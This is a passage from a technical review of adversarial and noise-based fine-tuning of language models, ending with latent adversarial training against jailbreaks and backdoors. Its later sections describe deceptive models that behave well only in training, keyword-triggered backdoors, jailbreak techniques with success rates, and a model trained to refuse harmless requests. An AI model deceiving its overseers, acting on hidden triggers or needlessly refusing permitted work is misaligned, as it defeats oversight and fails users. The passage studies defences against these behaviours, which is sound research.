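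They left transformers to future work. Extending the method to them is a large step because BERT-base has 12 attention computations in each of its 12 layers, and each computation produces one score for every pair of tokens. A text of 128 tokens therefore has about 2.4 million attention scores, compared with 98,304 numbers in its embeddings.

### JacHess: smoothing the lower part

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, penalise the part of the network that hidden-layer VAT constrains only indirectly. Their method, JacHess, limits how quickly each layer's hidden states change with the embeddings. For $K$ layers, the penalty is

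$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \lambda_1^{(k)} \lVert J^{(k)} \rVert_F + \lambda_2^{(k)} \sum_{d} \lVert H_d^{(k)} \rVert_F \Big)$$

The Jacobian $J^{(k)}$ contains the first derivatives of layer $k$'s hidden states with respect to the embeddings. The Hessian $H_d^{(k)}$ contains the second derivatives of hidden-state coordinate $d$, so it measures the network's own curvature, which vanishes from VAT's Hessian. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

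Computing these matrices in full would take too long, so JacHess estimates their norms. If $v$ is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, the average of $\lVert v^\top J \rVert^2$ equals $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, and one backward pass gives $v^\top J$. For the second derivatives, JacHess also samples only a few coordinates per layer. Sampling about 10 to 20 coordinates worked best, and 50 gave worse results.

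JacHess uses the Frobenius norm, which adds up sensitivity in all directions, as random perturbation training does. VAT targets only the most sensitive direction. JacHess also penalises every change in the hidden states, including changes that don't affect the prediction, which VAT ignores. A model can lower the JacHess penalty by shrinking its hidden states and letting later layer normalisation restore their scale, which is the reverse of VAT's loophole.

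The penalty uses no labels. In its unlabelled mode, JacHess alternates between ordinary fine-tuning on labelled data and minimising the penalty alone on 1,000 unlabelled texts. Jukić and Šnajder tested it on eight GLUE tasks, with at most 10,000 labelled examples for the larger ones. They also replaced 20% of the tokens in the test texts with a marker for unknown words. The average scores, in percent, were:

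| Model | Ordinary, clean text | JacHess, clean text | Ordinary, 20% replaced | JacHess, 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 78.3 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 69.4 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.4 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.8 | 89.5 | 78.6 | 82.9 |

OPT and Llama 2 are open decoders from Meta. On clean text, JacHess raised scores by 2.6 to 4.5 points. Further language-model training on unlabelled text raised Llama 2 only to 87.5, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. Applying the penalty to the labelled training texts gave 87.6, so most of Llama 2's gain depended on using separate texts. Jukić and Šnajder compared JacHess with other penalties on derivatives, but not with VAT.

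JacHess was already ahead on clean text, so its lead in the last two columns is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Replacing tokens lowered the small OPT model's score by 8.1 points after ordinary training and 3.5 after JacHess, a clear improvement. The drops were 8.2 and 6.6 points for Llama 2, and 5.7 points with either training method for the large OPT model. Random replacement is also a mild test, because the tokens are not chosen to cause errors.

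JacHess also made the models' confidence more reliable. For Llama 2, it halved the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.034 to 0.017. Llama 2's score depended on how the penalty was weighted across layers. It scored 89.5 when the penalty was heaviest on the layers that were already smoothest, but 81.9, well below ordinary fine-tuning, when it was heaviest on the least smooth layers. Training took 3.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning when the unlabelled set was as large as the training set. Jukić and Šnajder estimate that a tenth as much unlabelled text would reduce this to about 1.2 times.

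## Experiments on which layer to perturb and whether the direction must be worst-case

On images, training with random noise usually gave only part of VAT's improvement. For fine-tuned text models, several research groups have reported that random noise works as well as searching for the worst-case direction and trains faster. Others have found tests on which the search helps far more than noise does. These experiments perturb different layers, and the sizes of the perturbations differ by factors of many thousands.

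### Random noise in place of the search

Pereira and colleagues compared random noise with SMART, which applies VAT's penalty to the embeddings during fine-tuning. Their method, RAPT, picks one of BERT-base's first three layers at random for each batch. It adds normally distributed noise to that layer's hidden states and penalises the divergence between the clean and noisy predictions. They also tested a variant that adds noise only to the embeddings. They ran all the methods themselves on GLUE, with five runs per task:

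| Training | Development average | Test average | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 81.1 | 69.6 |
| SMART | 84.9 | 81.6 | 110.9 |
| Noise at the embeddings | 84.9 | 81.9 | |
| Noise in layers 1 to 3, best noise size | 85.1 | 81.8 | 86.7 |

Models trained with noise in the hidden layers scored 0.2 points higher on the development data than models trained with noise at the embeddings, and 0.1 points lower on the test data. These differences are too small to favour either method. Pereira and colleagues chose layers 1 to 3 because they worked best on the development data, which could explain the small lead there. Training with noise took 22% less time than SMART, but 25% more than ordinary fine-tuning.

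The results also support the suspicion that SMART's large gain on RTE came from a weak baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 69.3% on the development set in these runs, compared with 63.5% in the runs by Jiang and colleagues. SMART raised this to 70.8%, a gain of 1.5 points rather than 7.7.

A year earlier, *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) had removed SMART's search for the worst-case direction and kept the rest of its smoothness penalty. Its method, R3F, adds random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to every coordinate of the embeddings and penalises the symmetrised divergence between the model's predictions with and without the noise. A variant, R4F, also rescales the classification head so that it cannot amplify changes in the hidden states.

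With RoBERTa-large, R3F's best of ten runs matched SMART's published score on MNLI (91.1%), slightly exceeded it on CoLA (71.2 against 70.6), and fell well below it on RTE (88.5% against 92.0%). Taking the best of ten runs favours methods whose results vary a lot.

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to less "representational collapse", in which fine-tuning on one task destroys information useful for others. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. On every task, R3F or R4F beat both SMART and ordinary fine-tuning. The hidden states therefore remained more useful for other tasks, but the test doesn't show that smoothness was the reason.

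"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" estimates that R3F takes 4/3 as much computation as ordinary training, and SMART twice as much. This estimate includes only one backward pass for R3F, but the gradient has to go back through both the clean and the noisy computation. Counting both makes R3F take twice as much computation as ordinary training, and SMART three times as much. Under either count, R3F takes two thirds of SMART's computation.

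### Noise or dropout?

R3F's noise is probably too small to have produced the gains. In a linear approximation, noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ shifts a logit by about $10^{-5}$ times the length of the logit's gradient. Moving a prediction from 0.7 to 0.75 requires a logit shift of 0.25, so the gradient would need a length of about 25,000.

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, which could easily cause a change of that size if the clean and noisy passes used different dropout masks, as they do by default in standard software. The penalty would then mainly have trained the model to give the same answer whichever units dropout switched off. A run with the noise set to zero would have tested this, but they don't report one.

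A method called R-Drop does this deliberately. It runs each text twice with different dropout masks and penalises the divergence between the predictions. In *HyPe*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested R-Drop and R3F on BERT-large. Averaged over four small GLUE tasks, R-Drop scored 80.60, R3F 80.52 and ordinary fine-tuning 79.15. The closeness of the first two scores is consistent with R3F being R-Drop with a negligible amount of noise added.

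HyPe itself has a similar problem. It adds fresh noise to the input of every transformer layer and trains on the ordinary labelled loss, with no smoothness penalty. It averaged 80.75 on the same four tasks, slightly more than R-Drop. But Yuan and colleagues switched dropout off for HyPe and left it on for ordinary fine-tuning. With dropout on, HyPe's average fell to 79.92. They report no ordinary fine-tuning run with dropout off, so most of the gain could come from removing dropout.

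The size of the noise hardly mattered either. With standard deviations of $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, the average score across the four tasks was 80.5, 80.0, 80.0 and 80.2, respectively. If the noise were responsible for the gain, a thousandfold increase should have had some effect. The main reported average of 80.75 uses the better score from the two smallest noise sizes for each task.

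HyPe helped most on tasks where ordinary fine-tuning sometimes failed. On CoLA, it raised the average score of XLNet, another pretrained encoder, from 30.9 to 64.4. The ordinary fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of 25. On four larger datasets, where such failures are rare, HyPe raised RoBERTa-large's average by only about 0.2 points and slightly lowered its MNLI accuracy.

### Which layer

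Yuan and colleagues also restricted HyPe's noise to some of BERT-large's 24 layers:

| Layers with noise | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|
| None, with dropout | 79.15 |
| Lowest 6 | 79.54 |
| Lowest 12 | 79.92 |
| Highest 6 | 79.90 |
| Highest 12 | 80.22 |
| All 24 | 80.54 |

They conclude that perturbing higher layers works better than perturbing lower ones, and that perturbing more layers works better still. But each average comes from only three runs per task. Based on the spread they report for the main experiment, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap of 0.3 or 0.4 points between the higher and lower layers.

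In two other studies, by contrast, perturbing the lower layers tended to work better. RAPT worked best in layers 1 to 3. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, found that noise improved BERT wherever they injected it, and usually helped more in the lower layers. They attribute this to their penalty covering every layer above the injection point, so that noise injected lower down regularises more of the network.

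Their method is called layerwise noise stability regularisation (LNSR). It injects noise at the embeddings and penalises the squared change in the hidden states at every layer:

$$\sum_{k} \lambda_k \big\lVert h_k(x + r) - h_k(x) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the output of layer $k$, $r$ is the noise and $\lambda_k$ is the layer's weight. Like JacHess, LNSR penalises changes in the hidden states even when they don't affect the prediction. Hua and colleagues chose this penalty after injecting noise into a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The disturbance shrank quickly in the lower layers but became erratic around layers 14 to 20. Models with less disturbance in those layers tended to be more accurate.

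LNSR comes in two versions. The standard one uses Gaussian noise. The "in-manifold" version looks up a token's ten nearest neighbours among the embeddings and restricts the noise to the directions that lead towards them. The reasoning is that most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions lead to points unlike any real word. Hua and colleagues ran each method 25 times per task, far more than most studies of this kind:

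| Training | BERT-large, RTE | BERT-large, CoLA | RoBERTa-large, RTE | RoBERTa-large, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 60.5 | 81.0 | 65.3 |
| SMART | 72.2 | 63.2 | 82.4 | 65.8 |
| FreeLB | 71.9 | 63.4 | 82.9 | 64.9 |
| LNSR, Gaussian noise | 73.3 | 63.4 | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| LNSR, in-manifold noise | 74.3 | 63.4 | 82.9 | 65.9 |

On RTE, LNSR with Gaussian noise beat SMART by 1.1 points on BERT-large and trailed it by 0.9 points on RoBERTa-large. Both differences are about two standard errors, so whether noise or search does better seems to depend on the model. In-manifold noise did better, but its lead over SMART on RoBERTa-large is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 82.1 for RTE, apparently with the same setting, which would put it below SMART.

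In the ablation, when Hua and colleagues added Gaussian noise to BERT-large without the penalty, RTE rose only from 70.1 to 70.6 and CoLA fell slightly. Adding the penalty raised these scores to 73.3 and 63.4. Gaussian noise alone therefore had almost no effect, which is another reason to doubt that noise produced HyPe's gains. In-manifold noise without the penalty reached 73.1 on RTE, so at least on that task, choosing better directions helped nearly as much as adding the penalty.

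### Where the search helped

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, compared random noise with VAT in the same code. They gave both the same perturbation length, 0.001 for each token's embedding, and the same choice of penalty weights, then fine-tuned BERT-base. They measured accuracy on three kinds of test data:

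- ordinary development sets for question answering, inference and sentiment
- text from another domain, such as biomedical questions for a model trained on Wikipedia
- sets that researchers had built to fool such models. HANS, for example, contains sentence pairs that share all their words although one often doesn't follow from the other.

They tried three divergences: KL, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon. For small perturbations, each of these is a constant times the same quadratic expression, as their own derivation shows. Changing the divergence is then equivalent to changing the penalty's weight, so the spread between divergences gives a rough idea of how much the scores depend on the weight and on chance. The table shows the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning, in points, from the worst to the best divergence:

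| Penalty direction | Ordinary data | Other domains | Sets built to fool models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1.4 to 3.1 |
| Worst-case (VAT) | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 4.4 to 6.8 |

Searching for the worst-case direction added little or nothing on ordinary data and other domains. On the sets built to fool models, VAT's worst result was better than the best result with noise. With the KL divergence, HANS accuracy was 58.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 59.9% with noise and 67.7% with VAT, which is close to the 67.9% of BERT-large, a model three times the size.

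Dropout can't easily explain this difference, because both methods would have had the same dropout. However, Cheng and colleagues give one score per method without the spread between runs. The advantage also disappeared when they used half the texts without their labels. HANS accuracy was then between 51% and 55% with either method, close to guessing.

### Aiming at the encoder

*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the search for a worst-case perturbation often finds one that raises the loss by misleading the classification head while barely disturbing the encoder. This can happen when a small change in the encoder's final hidden states is enough to mislead the head. Training then makes the head more robust but teaches the encoder little.

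To check this, they perturbed BERT-base's embeddings during fine-tuning and measured the cosine similarity between the final hidden states before and after the perturbation. On film reviews and MNLI, ordinary adversarial training changed the hidden states a lot and raised accuracy by about a point. On HellaSWAG, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a description, it changed them no more than random noise did, and accuracy fell from 39.4% to 36.0%.

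Their remedy, CreAT, still perturbs the embeddings but adds the hidden states to the search objective:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x + r)\,\big] - \tau \cos\big(h(x),\, h(x + r)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the true label, $h$ is the final hidden states, and $\tau$ sets how much weight the search gives to disturbing them. With $\tau = 0$, this is ordinary adversarial training. CreAT uses true labels, so it isn't VAT, but VAT's search could include the same extra term.

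Wu and colleagues tested five tasks outside GLUE, including HellaSWAG, dialogue comprehension and school reading exams. They report average changes from ordinary fine-tuning of +0.1 points for FreeLB, −0.1 for SMART, −0.8 for ordinary adversarial training and +2.0 for CreAT. The five scores listed for FreeLB average 56.0, not the printed 56.4, so its change was −0.3. On MNLI, CreAT was no better than the other methods, scoring 85.3% against 85.6% for SMART.

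A smaller experiment separated the parts of the method:

| Perturbation | MNLI | DREAM (dialogue) | AlphaNLI (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Raises the loss | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Moves the hidden states | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Both (CreAT) | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

Random noise made almost no difference. The combined search clearly helped on DREAM and AlphaNLI, which supports the idea that earlier searches had a poor target. But Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that perturbing the hidden states is necessary for any gain. The MNLI results fit this claim poorly, since a search aimed only at the hidden states lowered accuracy.

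The search settings may also partly explain the drop on HellaSWAG. FreeLB scored 36.6% on that task with a step size of 0.1 and 39.8% with 0.001, so the step size alone can change the score by about three points.

### Two explanations, and very different radii

Fine-tuning may need only mild smoothing, which any direction provides. Alternatively, the searches may have been too weak or badly aimed to show what a worst-case direction can do. Judging between these explanations requires comparing how strongly each method disturbed the model.

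The table gives the typical shift of a logit, as a multiple of the length of its gradient. It assumes a text of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each, normally distributed gradient entries, a linear model and perturbations that use their full radius:

| Study | Random noise | Searched perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues, with SMART's published radius | 0.00001 | 0.0025 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.00004 | 0.011 |
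| Wu and colleagues | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| Pereira and colleagues, noise with largest coordinate 2 | 0.45 | 0.0025 |

The random noise was about 250 times weaker than SMART's perturbation in the R3F comparison and about 180 times stronger in the RAPT comparison, yet it roughly tied with SMART both times. GLUE accuracy evidently depends very little on the strength of the perturbation, so these ties provide almost no evidence about whether its direction matters.

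SMART's actual perturbations may have been larger than published, given the doubts about its released code. But a measurement by Pereira and colleagues suggests that they were small in these runs. SMART's perturbation changed the cosine similarity between the embedding of "country" and those of its nearest neighbours by at most 0.0004, compared with about a fifth for RAPT's noise in the hidden states.

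Cheng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both compared noise with a searched perturbation of the same length, which made the searched perturbation about 300 times stronger. Their results show that a stronger disturbance helps on harder tests, but not that noise would fail if it were scaled up to the same strength. RAPT's results suggest that BERT can tolerate noise that large.

For accuracy on GLUE, the first explanation seems right, though "mild smoothing" may overstate the effect of noise that hardly changes the prediction. For tests built to fool the model, the second explanation is more plausible. Training BERT with RAPT's large noise and evaluating it on HANS would be a simple test of whether the direction matters there.

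### Larger models

Work on larger models has mostly tested random noise, without searching for the worst-case direction. NEFTune (2023) adds uniform noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning and has no smoothness penalty. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites a rise from 29.79% to 64.69% for Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges whether an answer is better than a reference answer. The effect is far larger than in the GLUE results, but these judgements can depend on an answer's length and style as well as its accuracy.

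*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) tests noise in selected layers of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. It ranks the layers by signal-to-noise ratio and adds noise to those with the highest or lowest ratios. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama 3B did best with noise in high-ratio layers (39.4 against 38.3 without noise), while Mistral 7B did best with noise in three low-ratio layers (45.8 against 44.3). The best noise size varied between benchmarks. Picking the best of many settings would produce gains of a point or so by chance, and these results aren't evidence for perturbing any particular layer.

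Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, return to searched perturbations of the embeddings and combine them with methods such as LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. When training examples were few and the test text was misspelt or reordered, adversarial training helped these methods much more than it helped full fine-tuning. Like CreAT, their approach uses true labels.

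One argument against random noise is that a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and its first-order effect on the loss averages to zero. This is a fair objection to NEFTune, which trains only on the labelled loss. It applies less well to a smoothness penalty, because no perturbation has a first-order effect on the penalty, whatever its direction. A larger radius can therefore make up for the noise's random direction.

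## Latent adversarial training of chat models

Researchers perturbed the embeddings and hidden states of encoders such as BERT mainly to raise benchmark scores. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses the same kind of perturbation to stop a chat model from behaving badly on inputs that nobody thought to test. By 2018, computer-vision researchers were already training image classifiers on perturbed hidden layers, as a less compute-intensive way to make them robust to small pixel changes.

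### Jermyn's proposal

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed the method as a defence against deceptive models. Such a model might behave well while it detects that it is in training, then behave badly after release. Ordinary adversarial training would have to find a text that triggers the bad behaviour, which may be practically impossible. Jermyn's example is a model that misbehaves only when it is given a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can write that input, but the network should contain a "switch" that registers whether the solution is valid, and an algorithm with access to the hidden states could flip it directly.

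Jermyn calls the model in training the Agent and the algorithm that attacks it the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input, the Surgeon searches for a change to the Agent's hidden state that raises the loss, and training then updates the Agent to lower the loss with that change applied. As in VAT, training treats the change as a constant.

Jermyn had several doubts about the idea:

- A Surgeon with too much freedom always wins. It could make the Agent say any forbidden word by changing the last layer, and training against that would teach nothing useful. Jermyn suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, limiting how far it can move any activation, and letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer.
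- The Surgeon has to be much simpler than the Agent. A complicated one might have goals of its own and train the Agent to share them.
- The Agent's calculations could be so scrambled that no small change to the hidden state has a predictable effect. A deceptive model might end up this way, so Jermyn thinks LAT has to start before deception develops and can't repair a model afterwards.

In a comment on the post, Zeyu Qin argued that selectively changing a hidden state is no easier than searching for an input. This objection has some merit when the search follows gradients. Suppose the switch is a unit that outputs $\max(0, s-1)$, and $s$ is 0 on all ordinary text. The gradient with respect to $s$ is then zero, so it gives the search no direction for activating the switch. An algorithm could still try the units one at a time, which is far quicker than guessing a cryptographic key, but this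 fails if the network spreads the switch over many units.

### What the objectives require

Three papers from 2024 turned the idea into training objectives for language models. Write $h$ for the hidden states of a prompt and $r$ for the perturbation. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use untargeted LAT, which raises the loss on a desired output $y$ and then trains the model to produce $y$ anyway:

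$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert r_i \rVert \le \epsilon} -\log p(y_i \mid h_i + r_i, \theta)$$

This is VAT's objective with a given $y$ in place of the virtual label. Its gradient is not zero at $r = 0$, so the search needs no random offset. The label $y$ is the correct class for a classifier and can be the next word of a text for a language model, but someone still has to decide which texts are desirable.

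Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use targeted LAT. Each training prompt comes with a harmless answer $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$. The search minimises

$$-\log p(y^- \mid h + r) - \log\big(1 - p(y^+ \mid h + r)\big)$$

and training minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped. The perturbation covers only the prompt's tokens, since the two answers differ.

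Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, also steer towards a harmful answer, but they perturb the embeddings. Their first method, CAT, raises the probability of the safe answer, lowers that of the harmful one, and adds ordinary training on harmless conversations. Their second, CAPO, drops the harmless conversations and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $\theta_0$. With $e$ for the embeddings, it minimises

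$$\left(\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid e+r, \theta)}{p(y^+ \mid e, \theta_0)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid e+r, \theta)}{p(y^- \mid e, \theta_0)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is zero when the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high under the perturbation as in the original, unperturbed model.

| Method | What training requires | KL divergence to a model's own output |
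|---|---|---|
| VAT | Unlabelled inputs | To the current clean prediction, as the measure of smoothness |
| Untargeted LAT | Labels or desired texts | None |
| Targeted LAT | Harmful prompts with harmless and harmful answers, harmless conversations | To the original model on harmless prompts, to preserve ability (Llama 3 only) |
| CAT | The same | None |
| CAPO | Harmful prompts with safe and harmful answers | Implicitly to the original model, to prevent blanket refusal |

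Both kinds of LAT therefore use the labels or targets that VAT avoids. The KL term in targeted LAT resembles VAT's penalty, but Sheshadri and colleagues compute it without any perturbation. It keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original on harmless prompts but doesn't make the model smoother.

One good reason to bring back targets is that VAT would train a model that complies with a harmful request to comply more consistently. But many chat models already refuse plain harmful requests, and Llama 2 7B chat never complied with one in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. Its virtual label for these requests would be a refusal, and smoothing could in principle extend that refusal to nearby hidden states. None of the three papers includes this use of VAT as a baseline.

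### Untargeted LAT and hidden triggers

Casper and colleagues tested something close to Jermyn's switch in two models, Llama 2 7B chat and a DeBERTa-v3-large that they had trained to spot descriptions of people being injured. They implanted eight trojans in each model, meaning wrong behaviours tied to particular inputs, and then fine-tuned on clean data without the triggers. They compared LAT with perturbations of the embeddings and with random perturbations of the hidden states. LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa and layer 4 of 32 in Llama. They chose the layers by trial, tried several radii, and kept every perturbed value within the range of the unperturbed values in the batch. In Llama, each search step still had to run seven eighths of the network.

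On the text classifier, LAT was only slightly better than perturbing embeddings. Its improvement in the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary text and accuracy on difficult text was 1.1% larger for adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% larger for trojans. On an image classifier, its advantage against unfamiliar attacks was 68%.

The Llama 2 results depended on the data. With one dataset of harmless and harmful answers, LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did. With another, it made the model forget harmful text better but removed the same trojans less well. In some runs, every method, including LAT, left the trojans more entrenched. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They report that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and that they know of no principled way to set the radius. Their random perturbations were the same length as the adversarial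 ones, so stronger noise remains untested here too.

### Targeted LAT against jailbreaks and backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals and lowers that of harmful answers without any perturbation. They then added perturbations of the embeddings and of the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own radius, which they tuned. Four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were:

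| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-state perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of automated rewriting | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Success of prefilled answers | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Success of gradient-searched suffixes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Success of many-example prompts with a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
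| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

The perturbations clearly helped against attacks made of real text, but they lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The absolute attack success rates depend heavily on the automatic grader, however. With a different grader, the success rate of automated rewriting against the original Llama 3 was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the training methods ranked similarly. Sheshadri and colleagues also found through manual testing that some prompts still got past the trained model.

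The Llama 3 comparison doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed, because the last column also includes embedding perturbations. In a separate test on Llama 2, embedding perturbations alone lowered the success rate of automated rewriting from 17.7% to 3.0%, of prefilled answers from 27.7% to 4.3%, and of suffixes from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding the hidden layers gave the best average robustness, but there was little room left for improvement.

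The main baseline was R2D2, which trains on adversarial suffixes made of real tokens. It defended against suffixes about as well as the embedding perturbations did, but was weaker against rewriting (6.5%). R2D2 took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, compared with 9 times for the perturbation methods. The gap in GPU hours was much smaller, about 36 times.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested Llama 3 with an untargeted search, which only pushes the model away from refusing, in place of the targeted one. The resulting model was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, and much less robust against prefilled answers and suffixes. Untargeted training harmed general performance less. Targeting a specific harmful answer therefore helps against some attacks, but much of the benefit comes without it.

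The backdoor experiment is the best evidence for Jermyn's reasoning. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret keyword appeared. They then trained the models, without using the keywords, to prefer harmless answers. A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference training alone and to 2.7 with LAT added. For another, it rose from −10.1 to −4.3 and 2.5 respectively. The perturbations, at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, evidently elicited the bad behaviour without the text that triggers it. Adding LAT without any guesses at the keywords lowered MMLU by less than a point.

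They go too far in suggesting that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training. They knew roughly what the bad behaviour was (harmful compliance) and could steer towards it. Jermyn's deceptive model might do something that nobody has thought to specify. The less certain results of Casper and colleagues, who did not steer towards a particular behaviour, are probably a better guide to that case.

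Researchers also used LAT to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Retraining the models on two examples, up to 20 times, recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with LAT. LAT made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover, but much of it remained.

### Continuous adversarial training at the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues gave each token's embedding its own radius, between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, and used ten gradient steps. The safe answer was always the same one-sentence refusal. They fine-tuned five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 points. They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style. Each cell gives the percentages for the original model, CAT and CAPO, in that order:

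| Model | Harmless requests answered | Success of suffixes | Success of automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 70 / 5 / 17.5 | 27.5 / 15 / 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 97.5 / 65 / 90 | 25 / 5 / 0 | 40 / 40 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 / 100 / 64 | 87.5 / 17.5 / 20 | 90 / 77.5 / 7.5 |

CAT and CAPO both made suffix attacks much less successful. CAT did little against automated rewriting on two of the three models, while CAPO worked well on all three. Both methods also made the models worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 6.7 to 5.8 with CAT and 5.3 with CAPO. MMLU scores fell by less than four points in every case, but benchmarks like MMLU can miss this kind of damage because they usually leave out the formatting that puts a model into chat mode.

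Zephyr 7B, another open chat model, kept a good MMLU score after R2D2 training but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 97.5% after CAT training. It had partly learned to refuse requests because of how they were phrased. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their models, which is a reason to test refusals on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

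Finding one perturbation took 20 passes, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 suffix. Over all of training, CAPO used 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT used about 700 times fewer. A single large gradient step worked about as well as ten.

To check that the perturbations mattered, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no perturbation, and robustness did not improve. They don't report a run with random perturbations. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under suffix attacks, and suggest that one can substitute for the other. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, so the correlation was probably computed from four versions of Gemma. If these differed mainly in how strongly they had been trained, it is not surprising that the two losses changed together.

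### Latent paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) applies LAT to a problem that involves no attacker. A chat model can answer a question well but a paraphrase of it poorly. Fu and Barez collected Llama 2 13B chat's answers to 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, and compared the hidden states after layer 20 of 40. The hidden state for the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to lie further from that of the original question, though the distance correlated only modestly (0.36) with the loss in quality.

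Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, therefore looks for a long perturbation that leaves the loss on the reference answer almost unchanged:

$$\max_r \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert J(h + r) - J(h) \rvert \le \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the loss on the reference answer, and $\epsilon$ limits how much this loss changes, rather than the perturbation's length. This reverses VAT, which limits the length and maximises the change in output. The small change in loss is supposed to ensure that the perturbed state keeps its meaning. But if the search succeeds, the model already does almost as well at the perturbed state as at the clean one, so training on the perturbed state should teach it little beyond what ordinary fine-tuning does.

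The results fit this worry. Fu and Barez report that latent paraphrasing improves the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, and the worst-case rate counts only the least successful wording of each question. For Llama 3 8B, the worst-case rate was 1.4% with fine-tuning and 2.0% with latent paraphrasing. Ordinary untargeted LAT also reached 2.0%, and training with a penalty on differences between the answers to real paraphrases reached 3.1%. In a separate ablation on the same model and benchmark, latent paraphrasing scored 5.0%, which is 3 points above its score in the first comparison and a gap five times as large as its gain over fine-tuning there.

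The average win rate on Mistral 7B rose from 12.6% to 14.1%, and the choice of layer made little difference there. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. The largest gain came when Llama 3 had preference training afterwards, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Its average win rate was 31.5%, compared with 24.6% when ordinary fine-tuning came first.

### Low-rank LAT

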